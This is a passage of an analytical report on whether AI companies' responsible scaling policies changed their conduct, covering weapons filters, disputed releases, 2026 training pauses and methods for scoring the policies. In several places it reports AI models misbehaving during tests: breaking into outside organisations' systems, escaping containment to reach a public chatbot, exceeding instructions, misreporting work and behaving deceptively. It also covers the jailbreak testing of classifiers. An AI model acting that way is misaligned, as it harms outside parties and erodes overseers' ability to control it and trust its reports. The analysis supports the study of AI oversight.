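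The protesters and Amodei agreed about timing but not about what to do. The protesters wanted a ban, while Amodei still rejected a halt but wanted to go slower. On the day of the IPO, in remarks to CNBC reported by the Los Angeles Times, he compared the industry to someone who used to drive at 60 miles an hour and could now drive at 200. He said Anthropic would choose to drive at 90 (still 50% faster than before) and spend the rest of its effort on doing so safely.

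The response from governments and rivals is harder to connect to the filing. California's recommendations of 18 November included a possible cap on the use of AI to build its successors, but Newsom had been seeking expert advice since at least September. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside evaluators on 16 November and tied them to the White House accord. The clearest later step came from Anthropic itself. On 30 November, Amodei proposed legislation that included limits on recursive self-improvement, as Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. The 2023 plan had called for this advocacy, which came twenty days after the company said it had met the threshold.

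### Did the policies reassure people falsely?

Critics in 2023 feared that responsible scaling policies would make policymakers less worried about AI risk. The experience of California and New York gives little support to this, since legislators there cited the companies' policies as a reason to pass a law. The policies could still have falsely reassured some officials or journalists, making them less interested or less suspicious, and this would leave few traces in legislative records.

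The policies seem to help a company's reputation. *Will Anthropic's IPO lead to better AI regulation?* (2026), an opinion article in The Korea Times, lists Anthropic's RSP among the evidence that the company has "invested heavily in safety". But its author wasn't reassured, and describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computers during tests. The article calls for independent audits of AI safety controls, modelled on the audits of financial controls that American law has required since 2002.

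Some campaigners are harsher and accuse Anthropic of using safety as an image to attract investors, employees and the public, HeadTopics reports. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, says the company's leaders warn in public about uncontrollable systems while privately telling investors that recursive self-improvement is their competitive advantage. The public prospectus partly supports him. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi reads the prospectus as presenting recursive self-improvement as the core of the business plan, without which Anthropic would lose to its rivals. He also thinks the prospectus plays down both the danger and the company's willingness to pay for safety.

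The same prospectus warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", which an ordinary marketing document would not include, but companies have a legal reason to list every conceivable risk in a prospectus because investors can sue over omissions. The statement that Anthropic had met its threshold is better evidence of candour because it was a specific claim about the company, made nine days before the shares began trading, and an error would have left the company open to an embarrassing challenge.

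Some readers think such warnings are part of the marketing. The Nation's *The Gospel According to Anthropic* treats the prospectus as a statement of faith by an industry that exaggerates what its products are. A reader who doubts that a chatbot can reason is unlikely to worry when its maker announces that the chatbot will soon speed up research. A company's threshold can't create agreement about risk among this part of the public, because they distrust the company's judgement.

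A randomised survey could test whether the policies reassure people. General surveys on AI regulation can't show this, because someone can want stricter laws without having heard of a responsible scaling policy. Researchers would show half of the respondents a short, accurate description of a company's policy and the other half a neutral text about the company, then ask everyone whether the government should require outside safety tests. If the description lowers support for a law, the policy is reassuring. With about 1,000 people in each group, the survey would have a good chance of detecting a difference of six percentage points. Repeating it with a description that includes the revisions of February 2026 would also measure how much a broken promise weakens the reassurance.

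### Trust after a revised promise

Press coverage of the February revision focused on the lost pledge. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* opened with it, and The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* called the change a dramatic shift for a company often labelled one of the most safety-conscious. A board member defended the new approach as more flexible than "tying [ourselves] to the mast". The phrase refers to Odysseus, who had his crew bind him so that he could not steer towards the Sirens. The ropes were useful because he could not untie them at will, so the comparison supports the critics at least as well as the company.

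The Tech Trenches blog post *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* draws the broadest conclusion. It argues that the pause commitment was the only part of the policy that bound the company, and that Anthropic dropped it shortly before raising money at a higher valuation than OpenAI's and filing to go public. This overstates the case, because Anthropic kept the expensive filters and security measures it had built under the old policy. But the order of events is correct, and readers who notice it will trust Anthropic's next promise less.

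Anthropic's relations with its former allies became much worse over the year. Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, reports that prominent people in AI safety broke with the company before the IPO. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed". Anthropic replied that it was still trying to create a race to the top. The revised policy can't explain all of this hostility. Coxon and the protesters talk mostly about recursive self-improvement, and they would probably have objected to that even if the 2023 policy were unchanged.

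Distrust of this kind weakens the main way a threshold could affect the debate. When Anthropic announces that a model is dangerous, people who trust the company will take the warning seriously, while others will suspect advertising or an attempt to shape regulation in its favour. The warning may then do little to persuade people who weren't already worried about AI.

According to the Los Angeles Times, Amodei promised at the IPO that Anthropic would pace its training and releases and take "as long as is necessary" to be sure of its models' safety. The promise sounds much like the commitment Anthropic had dropped nine months earlier, but it has no thresholds or tests, so nobody could show that he had broken it. Eleven days later he announced a delay of at least six weeks in training the next model. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day, according to WPXI. One day's trading is weak evidence,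 but it gives no sign that investors objected to the delay.

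## Have they changed what the companies do?

The best evidence that a responsible scaling policy changed a company's conduct is the filters Anthropic built to stop its models from helping people make chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic's policy called for strong protection of this kind once a model reached the ASL-3 threshold. The filters took a lot of work, cost money to run and sometimes block innocent customers, so the company might not have built them without the policy.

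### The weapons filters

Anthropic's researchers described the method in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). They wrote rules for which kinds of content to allow and block, used a language model to turn those rules into many example conversations, and trained two filters on the examples. One filter checks the user's request, and the other checks the answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway through. A jailbreak that works on the model still has to get past both filters.

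Outsiders spent an estimated 3,000 hours attacking a prototype. Nobody found a universal jailbreak, a single technique that gets detailed answers to nearly all of a set of forbidden questions. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests and took a lot of computation to run, so the researchers built a lighter version. In automated tests with 10,000 jailbreak attempts, 86% succeeded against a model without filters and 4.4% against the same model with them. The filters increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7% and made it refuse about 38 more of every 10,000 ordinary requests.

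A public challenge in February 2025 went less well. Four people got through all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak. In January 2026, Anthropic reported a more efficient version of the filters that adds only about 1% to computing costs.

These are the company's own figures, and they measure how often a model gives forbidden answers, not how much harder it has become to make a weapon.

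Amodei lists the biological filters among the choices that cost Anthropic money. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi agrees that the choices on Amodei's list were expensive, but thinks other considerations forced Anthropic to make several of them.

### What a public goal did inside Anthropic

Karnofsky began advising Anthropic on its policy about a year after the company adopted it. He says that without something very much like the RSP, Anthropic would not have made its models as hard to jailbreak on weapons as they are. Researchers prioritized the filters largely because the policy pressured them to.

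Besides the research, engineers had to build the filters into the systems that serve customers, keep running costs low, and adapt those systems whenever the filters changed. Other staff dealt with customers whose harmless requests had been blocked, and decided who should get an exemption. Partners that offer Claude on their own platforms had to run the same filters. Many of the people whose help was needed had other priorities and their own ideas about what was dangerous.

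Karnofsky thinks a project like this would normally have produced weak protection, because a lot of things had to go right and only some people cared about it. The policy made it common knowledge that the company's leaders wanted strong protection. The Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, also took part in decisions across the company that could weaken the filters.

Anthropic then published a report explaining why it believed it met the ASL-3 standard. Karnofsky worked on the report and says it still influences decisions. When someone proposes to change a filter or grant an exemption, colleagues often point out that the company will have to explain this in the next update.

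Karnofsky has a stake in the question, since he helped invent these policies and led the 2026 revision. His account of the filters is still fairly credible because it describes specific work that other employees could contradict, and because he admits he is unsure whether the filters deserved so much effort.

The dates also fit his account. Anthropic published its method months before it activated the ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, as one would expect if staff were working to meet a requirement they expected. However, OpenAI strengthened its own biological safeguards that July. Either both companies' policies had an effect, or both were worried enough about a disaster, and being blamed for it, to act even without a policy.

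### Security and the later levels

Karnofsky thinks the policy's effect on security was mixed. It led Anthropic to expand its security work and concentrate on protecting model weights, especially by limiting how fast data can leave its systems, so that a thief would struggle to copy out a file as large as a model. He considers these limits a reasonable bet, but worries that Anthropic neglected many small, dull improvements that would have protected it against a wider range of attacks.

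Staff also disagreed about what the ASL-3 security standard meant. Some thought it required protection even against skilled employees with authorised access to the weights, which Karnofsky considers unrealistic in the time available. Others had a lower standard in mind, which he thinks Anthropic would probably have met even without the limits on outgoing data. If he's right, the policy made the company do extra work that wasn't necessary to comply.

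The later requirements worked less well. Nobody could see how to protect the weights from state-backed attackers in time, so the urgency of the ASL-3 work disappeared. According to Karnofsky, staff could either try solutions that were unlikely to work and would probably waste resources, or improve security gradually and hope the requirement wouldn't apply soon. The prospect of a forced pause also pressured them to conclude that their models were not dangerous.

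He concludes that a public goal works best when it is ambitious but achievable. His evidence fits that conclusion, but it would also fit if Anthropic had simply met the goals that did little harm to its business. The filters used some computing power and annoyed some customers, while protection against states might have made the company fall behind the leaders. Either way, his testimony suggests that public goals can lead to moderately burdensome safeguards, but it gives little reason to expect them to lead to safeguards that threaten the business.

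### Do companies keep voluntary promises?

Studies of compliance are scarce. The closest is probably *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which covers the sixteen companies that signed eight commitments to the American government from 2023 onwards. These aren't responsible scaling policies, but they overlap with them on testing and security. The researchers turned the commitments into a detailed scoring sheet and gave points for conduct the companies had publicly disclosed.

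OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average score was just over 50%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average score was 17% and eleven of the sixteen scored zero.

A company can score zero because it has poor security or because it keeps its security secret, so the low scores for securing model weights may make security look worse than it is. The high scores are also hard to interpret, because a company gets full marks for doing what it promised even if it was doing it before the promise. The study is therefore better evidence that companies differ in how openly they keep their promises than that the promises changed what they do.

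### Disputed releases

Critics have also accused companies of breaking specific rules in their own policies. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, tracks such cases. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, which Gallagher wrote on the group's behalf, describes several.

The Midas Project's complaint about OpenAI concerns GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model released in February 2026. It was the first model OpenAI classified as "High" in cybersecurity. The group says this rating should have triggered safeguards against misalignment, that is, against the model itself acting contrary to its developer's intentions. In its safety report, OpenAI said it was activating the associated safeguards, but acknowledged on page 29 that they might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

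OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous. It said the misalignment safeguards applied only if the model could also work autonomously over long periods, and that it had no robust way to test for that. thezvi and Adler, the former OpenAI researcher, both concluded that the wording was clear. Even on OpenAI's reading, the company treated its inability to measure an ability as a reason not to apply the safeguard that depended on it, whereas a cautious policy would apply the safeguard in that case.

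In its framework, Google promises new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026 it released a version of Gemini's Deep Think mode that scored 84.6% on a difficult reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. A spokesperson told The Midas Project that Deep Think ran on the older model, whose evaluations still applied, and later added that Google had done further tests and found the model safe to launch. A week later Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, which led the group to suspect that Deep Think had been running on a new model. This is unconfirmed, but the jump in performance alone seems large enough to meet Google's condition for new evaluations, and the company did not publish the extra tests it said it had run.

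The case against xAI, which makes the Grok models, is the easiest to judge because its policy set a numerical limit. xAI said it would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. One week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. xAI replied that the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher objects that losing control of a model may be a greater danger with coding agents, since they act on computers as well as talk. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%. xAI may have trained that model until it passed, which would mean the limit had some effect, or the result may be a coincidence.

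Anthropic avoided a similar accusation by changing its rule first. In 2023 it had promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. On the day Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 protections, Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* pointed out that the current policy didn't define ASL-4. Anthropic called the 2023 text outdated and later added that the policy did set capability thresholds for ASL-4. The original promise had also covered tests to warn that a model was approaching those thresholds, and the tests were missing. Anthropic had not broken the policy in force that day, but someone who had relied on the 2023 version didn't get what it promised.

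All three companies accused of breaking a rule in force said that the rule did not cover the model, and no independent body could settle the dispute before release. These cases come from critics who were looking for failures, so they don't establish how often companies comply. They do show that a written threshold or test can fail to constrain a release.

### Break-ins during tests

In 2026, models from several leading developers got into other organisations' computer systems during tests. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists cases at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google. Anthropic's staff reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that Claude had broken into three organisations. Google disclosed that Gemini had broken into three companies only after the Wall Street Journal asked about it.

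All four developers' policies contained every element in METR's 2025 comparison, so a complete policy doesn't prevent this kind of failure. One reason is that the companies had concentrated their protections elsewhere. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that the safeguards on the company's public products would probably have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. In its research systems, OpenAI monitored frontier training runs and employees' use of the models, which it considered the riskiest activities, but it acknowledges that it did not monitor every test in which a model could use tools.

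The break-ins don't show that the policies were useless. They caused no catastrophe of the kind the policies were mainly written to prevent, and nobody knows whether more break-ins would have happened without the policies. Comparing these companies with developers that have no policy wouldn't answer that question, because a developer that doesn't examine its test runs will have no break-ins to report. Anthropic's review may reflect well on its practices even though the results were embarrassing.

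### The pauses and delays of 2026

In February 2026 Karnofsky wrote that he didn't believe any frontier company would voluntarily pause or significantly slow its work because of a policy like this. Between August and November, OpenAI and Anthropic held back work on new models several times.

| When | What the company held back | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | OpenAI: work on its Astra model that did not meet new security controls | Tests could not rule out "Critical" ability in cyberattacks |
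| August | OpenAI: two weeks of reinforcement learning on models meant for release, and its largest planned run until 28 August | The Hugging Face attack and the evidence about Astra |
| September | OpenAI: training and evaluation of its most capable models | Work on safety and security |
| 28 September | OpenAI: the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model overstepped its instructions and reported poorly on its work |
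| 30 November | Anthropic: pretraining of its next model, from November to January | A higher standard of safety |

The first of these has the clearest link to a policy. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company couldn't rule out that Astra met its definition of "Critical", and therefore announced the restrictions. The framework requires stronger safeguards for a model at that level during development as well as before release. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that this might be the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing one of its own models because of cyber risks.

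The Hugging Face attack did more to cause the wider pause. OpenAI stopped research runs in which its frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access immediately after the attack, before the tests that raised the alarm about Astra. Altman explained the August pause by saying that "we always said we would take action" if capabilities outpaced safety, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI pauses frontier reinforcement learning*. His explanation refers to the policy's general intent rather than a particular rule. OpenAI also wrote that it needed an approach beyond the existing framework.

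OpenAI began to require its new monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol could use tools. It had rated Sol only "High", so the "Critical" threshold can't explain that rule. On 7 August it extended the monitoring to every use of Astra with tools, and it attributes this stricter rule to the threshold. OpenAI might have monitored its most capable model more closely anyway, but this is still good evidence that the policy affected at least the timing and strictness of the controls.

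Employees were also pushing for restraint. In late July, more than 1,000 people at the major AI companies signed a petition for a mechanism to slow development, according to The Business Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026). That same month, Altman said he had talked to White House officials about the need to pace development. Coxon's resignation, which drew far more public attention, came on 8 September, too late to have influenced the August pause.

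Anthropic chose differently in August, saying that a pause on its most capable models would be unnecessary if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Both companies had policies, and models from both had recently broken into outside systems. OpenAI paused even though its policy allowed it to relax some safeguards when a rival was less careful. Anthropic had promised for more than two years to pause, but did not. The strictness of the companies' written commitments would have been a poor predictor of which one paused first.

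OpenAI's September pause followed more incidents. InfoCom relays a TechCrunch report that an agent had gained access to a public chatbot during a training exercise. OpenAI had therefore found a new gap in its containment only weeks after strengthening it. The company now says that frontier models should train without live internet access. Because this rule responds to a specific escape, it is more likely to have come from that escape than from a document written in 2025.

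OpenAI's decision to hold off on releasing GPT-6.1 Astra is harder to classify. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authority and telling users what it had done, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor, according to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026). Jain described a trade-off, since a model that stops to ask permission too often can seem lazy, and GPT-6.1 Astra had improved on laziness.

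The Preparedness Framework may have influenced this decision. OpenAI had rated the original Astra "Critical" and said that models with such abilities must meet a very high standard of alignment. A successor that was worse at staying within its authority would have trouble meeting that standard. But customers also dislike a product that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work, and OpenAI had disclosed only days earlier that its agents had accessed American government websites. Waiting was also easier because the company already had the original Astra to sell. OpenAI publicly cited a high internal standard but no particular threshold.

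The law is a weak explanation for OpenAI's restraint. The American laws don't themselves require a pause. The EU's code is stricter, and fines became possible on 2 August, but OpenAI didn't mention the code in its posts about the August pause.

### Anthropic's six weeks

Anthropic's current policy doesn't seem to have required its delay, since the company had neither a clear lead nor rivals known to have contained the risk. Amodei says that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and that no security incident prompted the decision.

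According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Anthropic's prospectus of 26 October disclosed that the company had recently chosen to delay pretraining by more than a month to protect its weights from theft. METR's report on Anthropic's faster progress, the company's statement that it had met its threshold for AI research, and the protest outside its headquarters all came later, so those pressures can't explain the delay. The decision may well have followed Amodei's September essay, however. He had urged the whole industry to slow down, so he would have found it awkward to start training the next model on schedule.

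The policy could still have contributed indirectly. It had made protection against theft a central concern at Anthropic for three years, and the company was approaching a threshold at which it planned ambitious security research. The delay gave Anthropic time to do some of this work. Mathur reports that the company moved more than 100 additional employees to safety and security projects, set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, and fixed more than 18,000 security issues. The old policy could have required a pause of years, far longer than this six-week delay.

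Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or can confirm when training begins. That was a fair complaint about earlier pauses, but it overlooks the six METR employees who have had access to the company since October and could in principle check. The blog is more convincing about how much Anthropic gave up. Anthropic released new models in September and November, so the delay didn't interrupt its current products. The rise in its shares on the day of the announcement doesn't prove that investors approved, because funds that track MSCI's global indexes had to buy the stock that day. Amodei has said that the earlier decision to hold back the Mythos model from February to June probably lost the company much of its lead.

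Anthropic also introduced a 14-day waiting period after it trains a model that advances the frontier. Until the period ends, it won't use the model for research meant to make future models more capable. Amodei calls the rule an experiment, and he wants the law to require a much longer wait of 60 to 90 days for everyone. The rule exempts work on alignment, security and safety. Anthropic decides which projects are exempt, and some, such as work on better training methods, can serve both safety and capability.

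## How can the commitments themselves be measured?

To judge whether a company keeps its promises, one has to know what it promised and whether the promise has changed since last year. Researchers have tried to measure both. SaferAI, a research group specialising in AI risk management, grades each policy on its contents. Louis Yiven Zhu of the Oxford Internet Institute compares successive versions of a policy and counts the changes the company didn't tell readers about.

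### How SaferAI marks a policy

For *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*, SaferAI marked the policies of all twelve companies on 65 criteria. It adapted these from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have had decades to learn how to manage severe risks. The criteria fall into four groups, each worth a quarter of the total:

- **Risk identification:** does the company look for dangers, including ones nobody has listed yet, and work out how each could lead to harm?
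- **Risk analysis and evaluation:** does it state how much risk it will accept, and turn that into thresholds for its models and safeguards?
- **Risk treatment:** does it describe its safeguards precisely, give evidence that they work and keep monitoring them?
- **Risk governance:** who makes the decisions, who can object, who audits the company, and what does the public learn?

Each criterion has a checklist. To score well on risk tolerance, for example, a policy must state the most harm the company would accept in each area, such as a number of deaths from biological weapons. The scorers choose a mark of 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%. A policy that doesn't mention the subject gets 0%, and one that covers it fairly well but leaves important gaps gets 50%. Scorers give more credit for firm wording, such as "will", than for tentative wording, such as "may consider".

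One researcher marked the first three groups and another marked governance. Two more then reviewed all 780 marks. SaferAI published the quotation and reasoning behind each mark, so a critic can dispute one without rejecting the whole exercise.

The weights determine how much any one promise affects the score. A commitment to halt development when safeguards fall short makes up 20% of a subgroup, which makes up 65% of risk analysis, which is a quarter of the total. The commitment is therefore worth 3.25% of the final score (0.20 × 0.65 × 0.25), less than the 5% for listing the main risks in the research literature. Anthropic got half marks for its commitment to halt, and losing them would have lowered its score by only 1.6 points. If the pause is the central part of these policies, the total gives it too little weight.

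### The results

*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) collects every public version of the twelve policies up to September 2026. The table lists SaferAI's scores beside the dates in that collection.

| Company | SaferAI's score | Version scored | Next version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | May 2025 | February 2026 |
| OpenAI | 33% | April 2025 | – |
| G42 | 24% | February 2025 | – |
| Meta | 21% | February 2025 | April 2026 |
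| Google DeepMind | 20% | September 2025 | April 2026 |
| Microsoft | 18% | February 2025 | February 2026 |
| Amazon | 18% | February 2025 | – |
| xAI | 16% | August 2025 | December 2025 |
| Nvidia | 16% | February 2025 | – |
| Magic | 11% | July 2024 | – |
| Naver | 10% | June 2024 | July 2026 |
| Cohere | 8% | February 2025 | – |

The median score was 18%. These scores come from the latest version of the paper, from spring 2026, but six of the twelve companies have since replaced the text that SaferAI scored. Anthropic's 34% is for version 2.2 of its policy, which still contained its pause commitment.

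SaferAI deliberately set a high standard, so the low totals matter less than the gaps that nearly all the policies share. Nine companies scored zero on looking for unknown risks, and the other three scored at most 10%. No company stated the highest probability it would accept for a given amount of harm. OpenAI, for example, defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but doesn't say what probability of it would be acceptable. The companies also set no measurable standards for their misuse safeguards, such as letting fewer than 1% of jailbreaks succeed.

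The median score on safeguards against losing control of a model was 6%, because most companies described research they hoped to do. Seven companies scored zero on internal audits of AI risk. None promised to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference.

Some of these gaps are easier to excuse than others. A company that copied its peers' best practices would score 75% for governance but only 39% for risk analysis. Banks and airlines have had risk committees and auditors for a long time, so AI companies could adopt them now. But perhaps nobody yet knows how to calculate an acceptable probability of an AI catastrophe.

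### How much do the scores depend on the scorer?

Anthropic's lead over OpenAI depends on the weights. Anthropic scored much higher on governance, while OpenAI scored higher on identifying and analysing risks. OpenAI would come first if governance counted for less than about 19% of the total, instead of 25%, and the other groups shared the rest equally. Cohere scored so far below both companies that no reasonable weights would put it ahead of either.

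The marks also require judgement, since reasonable people can disagree about whether a passage deserves 25% or 50%. SaferAI's reviewers discussed their marks until few disagreements remained. That probably made the marks more consistent, but the published scores don't show how much independent scorers would have differed.

G42's third place should be interpreted with particular care because SaferAI, which set the criteria, also helped write G42's policy, as the paper discloses. The policy is therefore likely to fit the criteria well, even if the marking is fair.

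SaferAI also scores companies on their written commitments. A company gets credit for having a threshold even if the threshold is far too high, and for promising an audit even if it later hires a poor auditor. xAI promised in its policy to share test results, then released Grok 4 without the usual safety report. Companies outside the leading five had the best mark on 16 of the 65 criteria, and SaferAI suggests that ambitious promises may be easier for companies under less pressure to carry them out. A developer whose models are nowhere near a threshold can promise very strict measures that it won't have to carry out until they reach it.

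### How Zhu counts silent changes

Zhu starts by listing every commitment in the older version of a policy, meaning any statement of what the company does or will do, from "must" down to "may". Zhu then finds the matching passage for each one in the newer version and looks for new commitments.

A change is material if it alters at least one of six things:

- what the commitment covers
- the threshold or event that triggers it
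- who has to act
- how binding it is
- what the company will disclose
- what the company must do after a given result.

Rewording that leaves all six alone doesn't count.

Zhu then asks what someone would learn from the company's own account of the revision, such as a changelog or a blog post, without comparing the two texts. There are three possible answers:

- **Announced:** the reader would learn that this commitment changed and in which direction. Meta's 2026 changelog states that its response to a high-risk model changed from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations".
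- **Partly announced:** the account mentions the commitment, or the group it belongs to, but not what happened to it. Microsoft used to discuss improvements to its policy every six months and now does so at least every twelve. Its changelog mentions only "adjusting the update cadence".
- **Silent:** the account doesn't mention the change at all. In 2025 OpenAI replaced a promise to keep enabling access for outside researchers and governments with a discretionary clause on outside evaluation. None of the twelve items in its changelog mentions this.

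The silent revision rate is the share of material changes that the account doesn't identify. It has a strict form, which treats a partial announcement as silence, and a lenient form, which doesn't:

strict rate = (silent + partly announced) ÷ all material changes

lenient rate = silent ÷ all material changes

Suppose a company makes 20 material changes, fully announces 7, partly announces 7 and says nothing about 6. The strict rate of unannounced changes includes the partly announced ones, so it is (6 + 7) ÷ 20 = 65%. The lenient rate excludes them, so it is 6 ÷ 20 = 30%. The 35-percentage-point gap is the share of changes that the company partly announced.

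### What changed without notice

Zhu traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of policy versions from seven companies. Companies explained the revision for eight of the pairs. The other four were all from xAI, which published no explanation.

| Measure | Count | Result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict silent revision rate | 252 of 392 | 64% | 59–69% |
| Lenient silent revision rate | 118 of 392 | 30% | 26–35% |
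| Changes to existing commitments that weaken, remove or relocate them | 230 of 306 | 75% | 70–80% |
| Weakenings that are silent (strict) | 130 of 187 | 70% | 63–76% |
| Strengthenings that are silent (strict) | 28 of 54 | 52% | 39–65% |

The intervals in the last two rows come from applying Zhu's formula to the published counts. "Weakenings" here include commitments that a company removed or moved to another document.

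Much as in the invented example, companies clearly announced about a third of their changes, partly announced another third and did not mention the rest. The strict rate, which counts partly announced changes as unannounced, ranged from 48% for Google DeepMind's latest revision to 86% for Microsoft's.

One of the silent changes softened Anthropic's pause commitment. Under version 2.0, from October 2024, if a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that weren't ready, the company would "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels". Zhu found no mention of this change in Anthropic's changelog, so anyone relying on the changelog would have missed an early step towards what the company did openly in February 2026.

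Anthropic explained the February revision in more than 14,000 words, yet 58 of its 86 material changes counted as silent under the strict standard. For example, the company never mentioned dropping a promise to keep a list of other capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. Google DeepMind's threshold for automated AI research used to include the example of doubling the 2020–2024 rate of progress. The company deleted the figure and the dates while announcing that it had "sharpened" its definitions. SaferAI lowered Google DeepMind's marks for the same edit, so the two methods agree here.

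Longer explanations didn't help readers much, but those with more separate items tended to leave less out. The evidence for that pattern is weak because there were only eight pairs. The most reliable way to avoid omissions is to publish a redline, a copy of the policy with every edit marked. When Anthropic updated its policy from version 3.0 to 3.1, the redline showed all five material changes, while the changelog and version history together included only three.

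Even with a redline, readers must work out which edits matter, and companies can meet existing duties to explain a revision with a general statement. Zhu therefore wants the law to require a list of every material change and its direction. The strict rate was 60% for revisions before California's law took effect and 67% for those after it. There were too few revisions to judge the law, but there is no sign that it made companies more open.

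### How solid are Zhu's numbers?

The 75% figure covers only changes to existing commitments and leaves out 173 commitments that companies added. When those are included, just under half of all material changes weakened a commitment. Counting changes can't determine whether the new commitments were as valuable as the old ones that companies weakened.

The difference between weakenings and strengthenings also depends on using the strict standard. On the lenient one, 33% of weakenings and 30% of strengthenings were silent, a gap that chance could easily produce. So companies left out weakenings about as often as strengthenings, but they more often mentioned weakenings without making the direction clear. That pattern held in seven of the eight revisions, though sometimes by a very small margin. It may be unintentional, since the people who write a changelog may be more enthusiastic about what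 they added.

The coding is a bigger worry. A Claude model did the first pass, and Zhu decided the disputed cases. Later checks also used Claude models, all working from Zhu's rules, and no other person coded the changes independently. Agreement was close on which changes were material, but weaker on whether a company had announced a change, partly announced it or said nothing. On Krippendorff's alpha, a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance-level agreement, two models that had not done the earlier coding scored 0.59 and 0.60 against Zhu's decisions, below the usual minimum of 0.667 for even tentative conclusions.

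Such disagreements can change the results a lot. When Zhu re-examined the disputed cases, the lenient rate fell from 53% to 30%, while the strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%. The published interval for the lenient rate, 26% to 35%, doesn't include this uncertainty. The strict rate is more reliable because most of the recoding moved changes from silent to partly announced, which doesn't affect the strict rate. The obvious next step is to have independent people code the changes, especially since Anthropic makes Claude and Anthropic's policy accounts for 165 of the 392 changes.

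The rate also depends on how finely one divides a policy. Suppose a company changes four commitments in its section on security and clearly announces one of them. Three of the four changes are silent, so the rate is 75% if each commitment counts separately. If the section counts as one unit, and one clear announcement is enough, the rate is zero. Zhu recalculated the results this way and got 49% on the strict standard and 20% on the lenient one. The figure for single commitments is more useful to someone who relies on a particular promise, such as an employee or auditor. The section figure is closer to the experience of someone who wants the general picture.

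Either way, every change counts equally. Anthropic's removal of its pause commitment has the same weight as Microsoft's change to a review schedule, and it lowers the silent revision rate because Anthropic explained it. The rate measures how well a company reports its changes, so a company could drop all its commitments and still get the best score, zero, if it reported each change.

### Writing for the score

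SaferAI hopes that public marks will push companies to improve, but a company can also raise its mark by writing a paragraph for each item on the checklist without changing what it does. SaferAI acknowledges that its marks may encourage companies to make promises mainly for their reputation. As the marks become better known, they will become a worse measure of what a company would have written without them.

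The silent revision rate is easier to manipulate. A company that publishes no account of its changes, such as xAI, has no rate at all. In a ranking, that looks better than Microsoft's 86%, although xAI's readers learn less. Companies can also avoid a bad rate by making only vague commitments, because a promise to take "appropriate" measures is hard to weaken. They can also change a text without giving it a new version number. Zhu found nine files that companies had replaced in this way, most of them with trivial corrections. But in March 2025 Meta narrowed its framework to exclude models that only matched the most capable ones available.

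Using the two measures together would make this harder. SaferAI's criteria penalise vague wording, and Zhu's method exposes companies that quietly delete the passages that earned them a good mark. Researchers could also vary some criteria from year to year and publish them only after the companies had published their policies.

### Adding conduct to the score

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) avoids part of the problem by also grading what companies do. It grades nine companies on 37 indicators, only four of which concern safety frameworks. The rest cover topics such as current harms, governance and information sharing. According to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*, seven researchers and governance experts set the grades, using public data and information from the companies.

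Anthropic got the highest grade, a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C. Meta's D+ put it well below Google DeepMind, whereas SaferAI scored Meta one point higher than Google DeepMind. Meta's policy describes threats in more detail and uses firmer language than Google DeepMind's, but those strengths count for less in an index with so many other indicators.

Including conduct makes a grade harder to earn with words alone, but also harder to interpret. OpenAI fell from a C+ to a C in half a year, and the overall grade can't show whether its policy, its conduct or the graders' opinion had changed. The four companies that did not answer the institute's survey (Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral) took the bottom four places. They may be less careful, or the graders may have had less evidence in their favour. Mistral objected that the index doesn't suit companies that let users download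 and modify their models.

The institute also campaigns for limits on AI, so it has an interest in giving low grades. Still, it gave Anthropic the top ranking four months before publishing a statement that condemned the company, which suggests that the grades don't simply reflect its campaigning.

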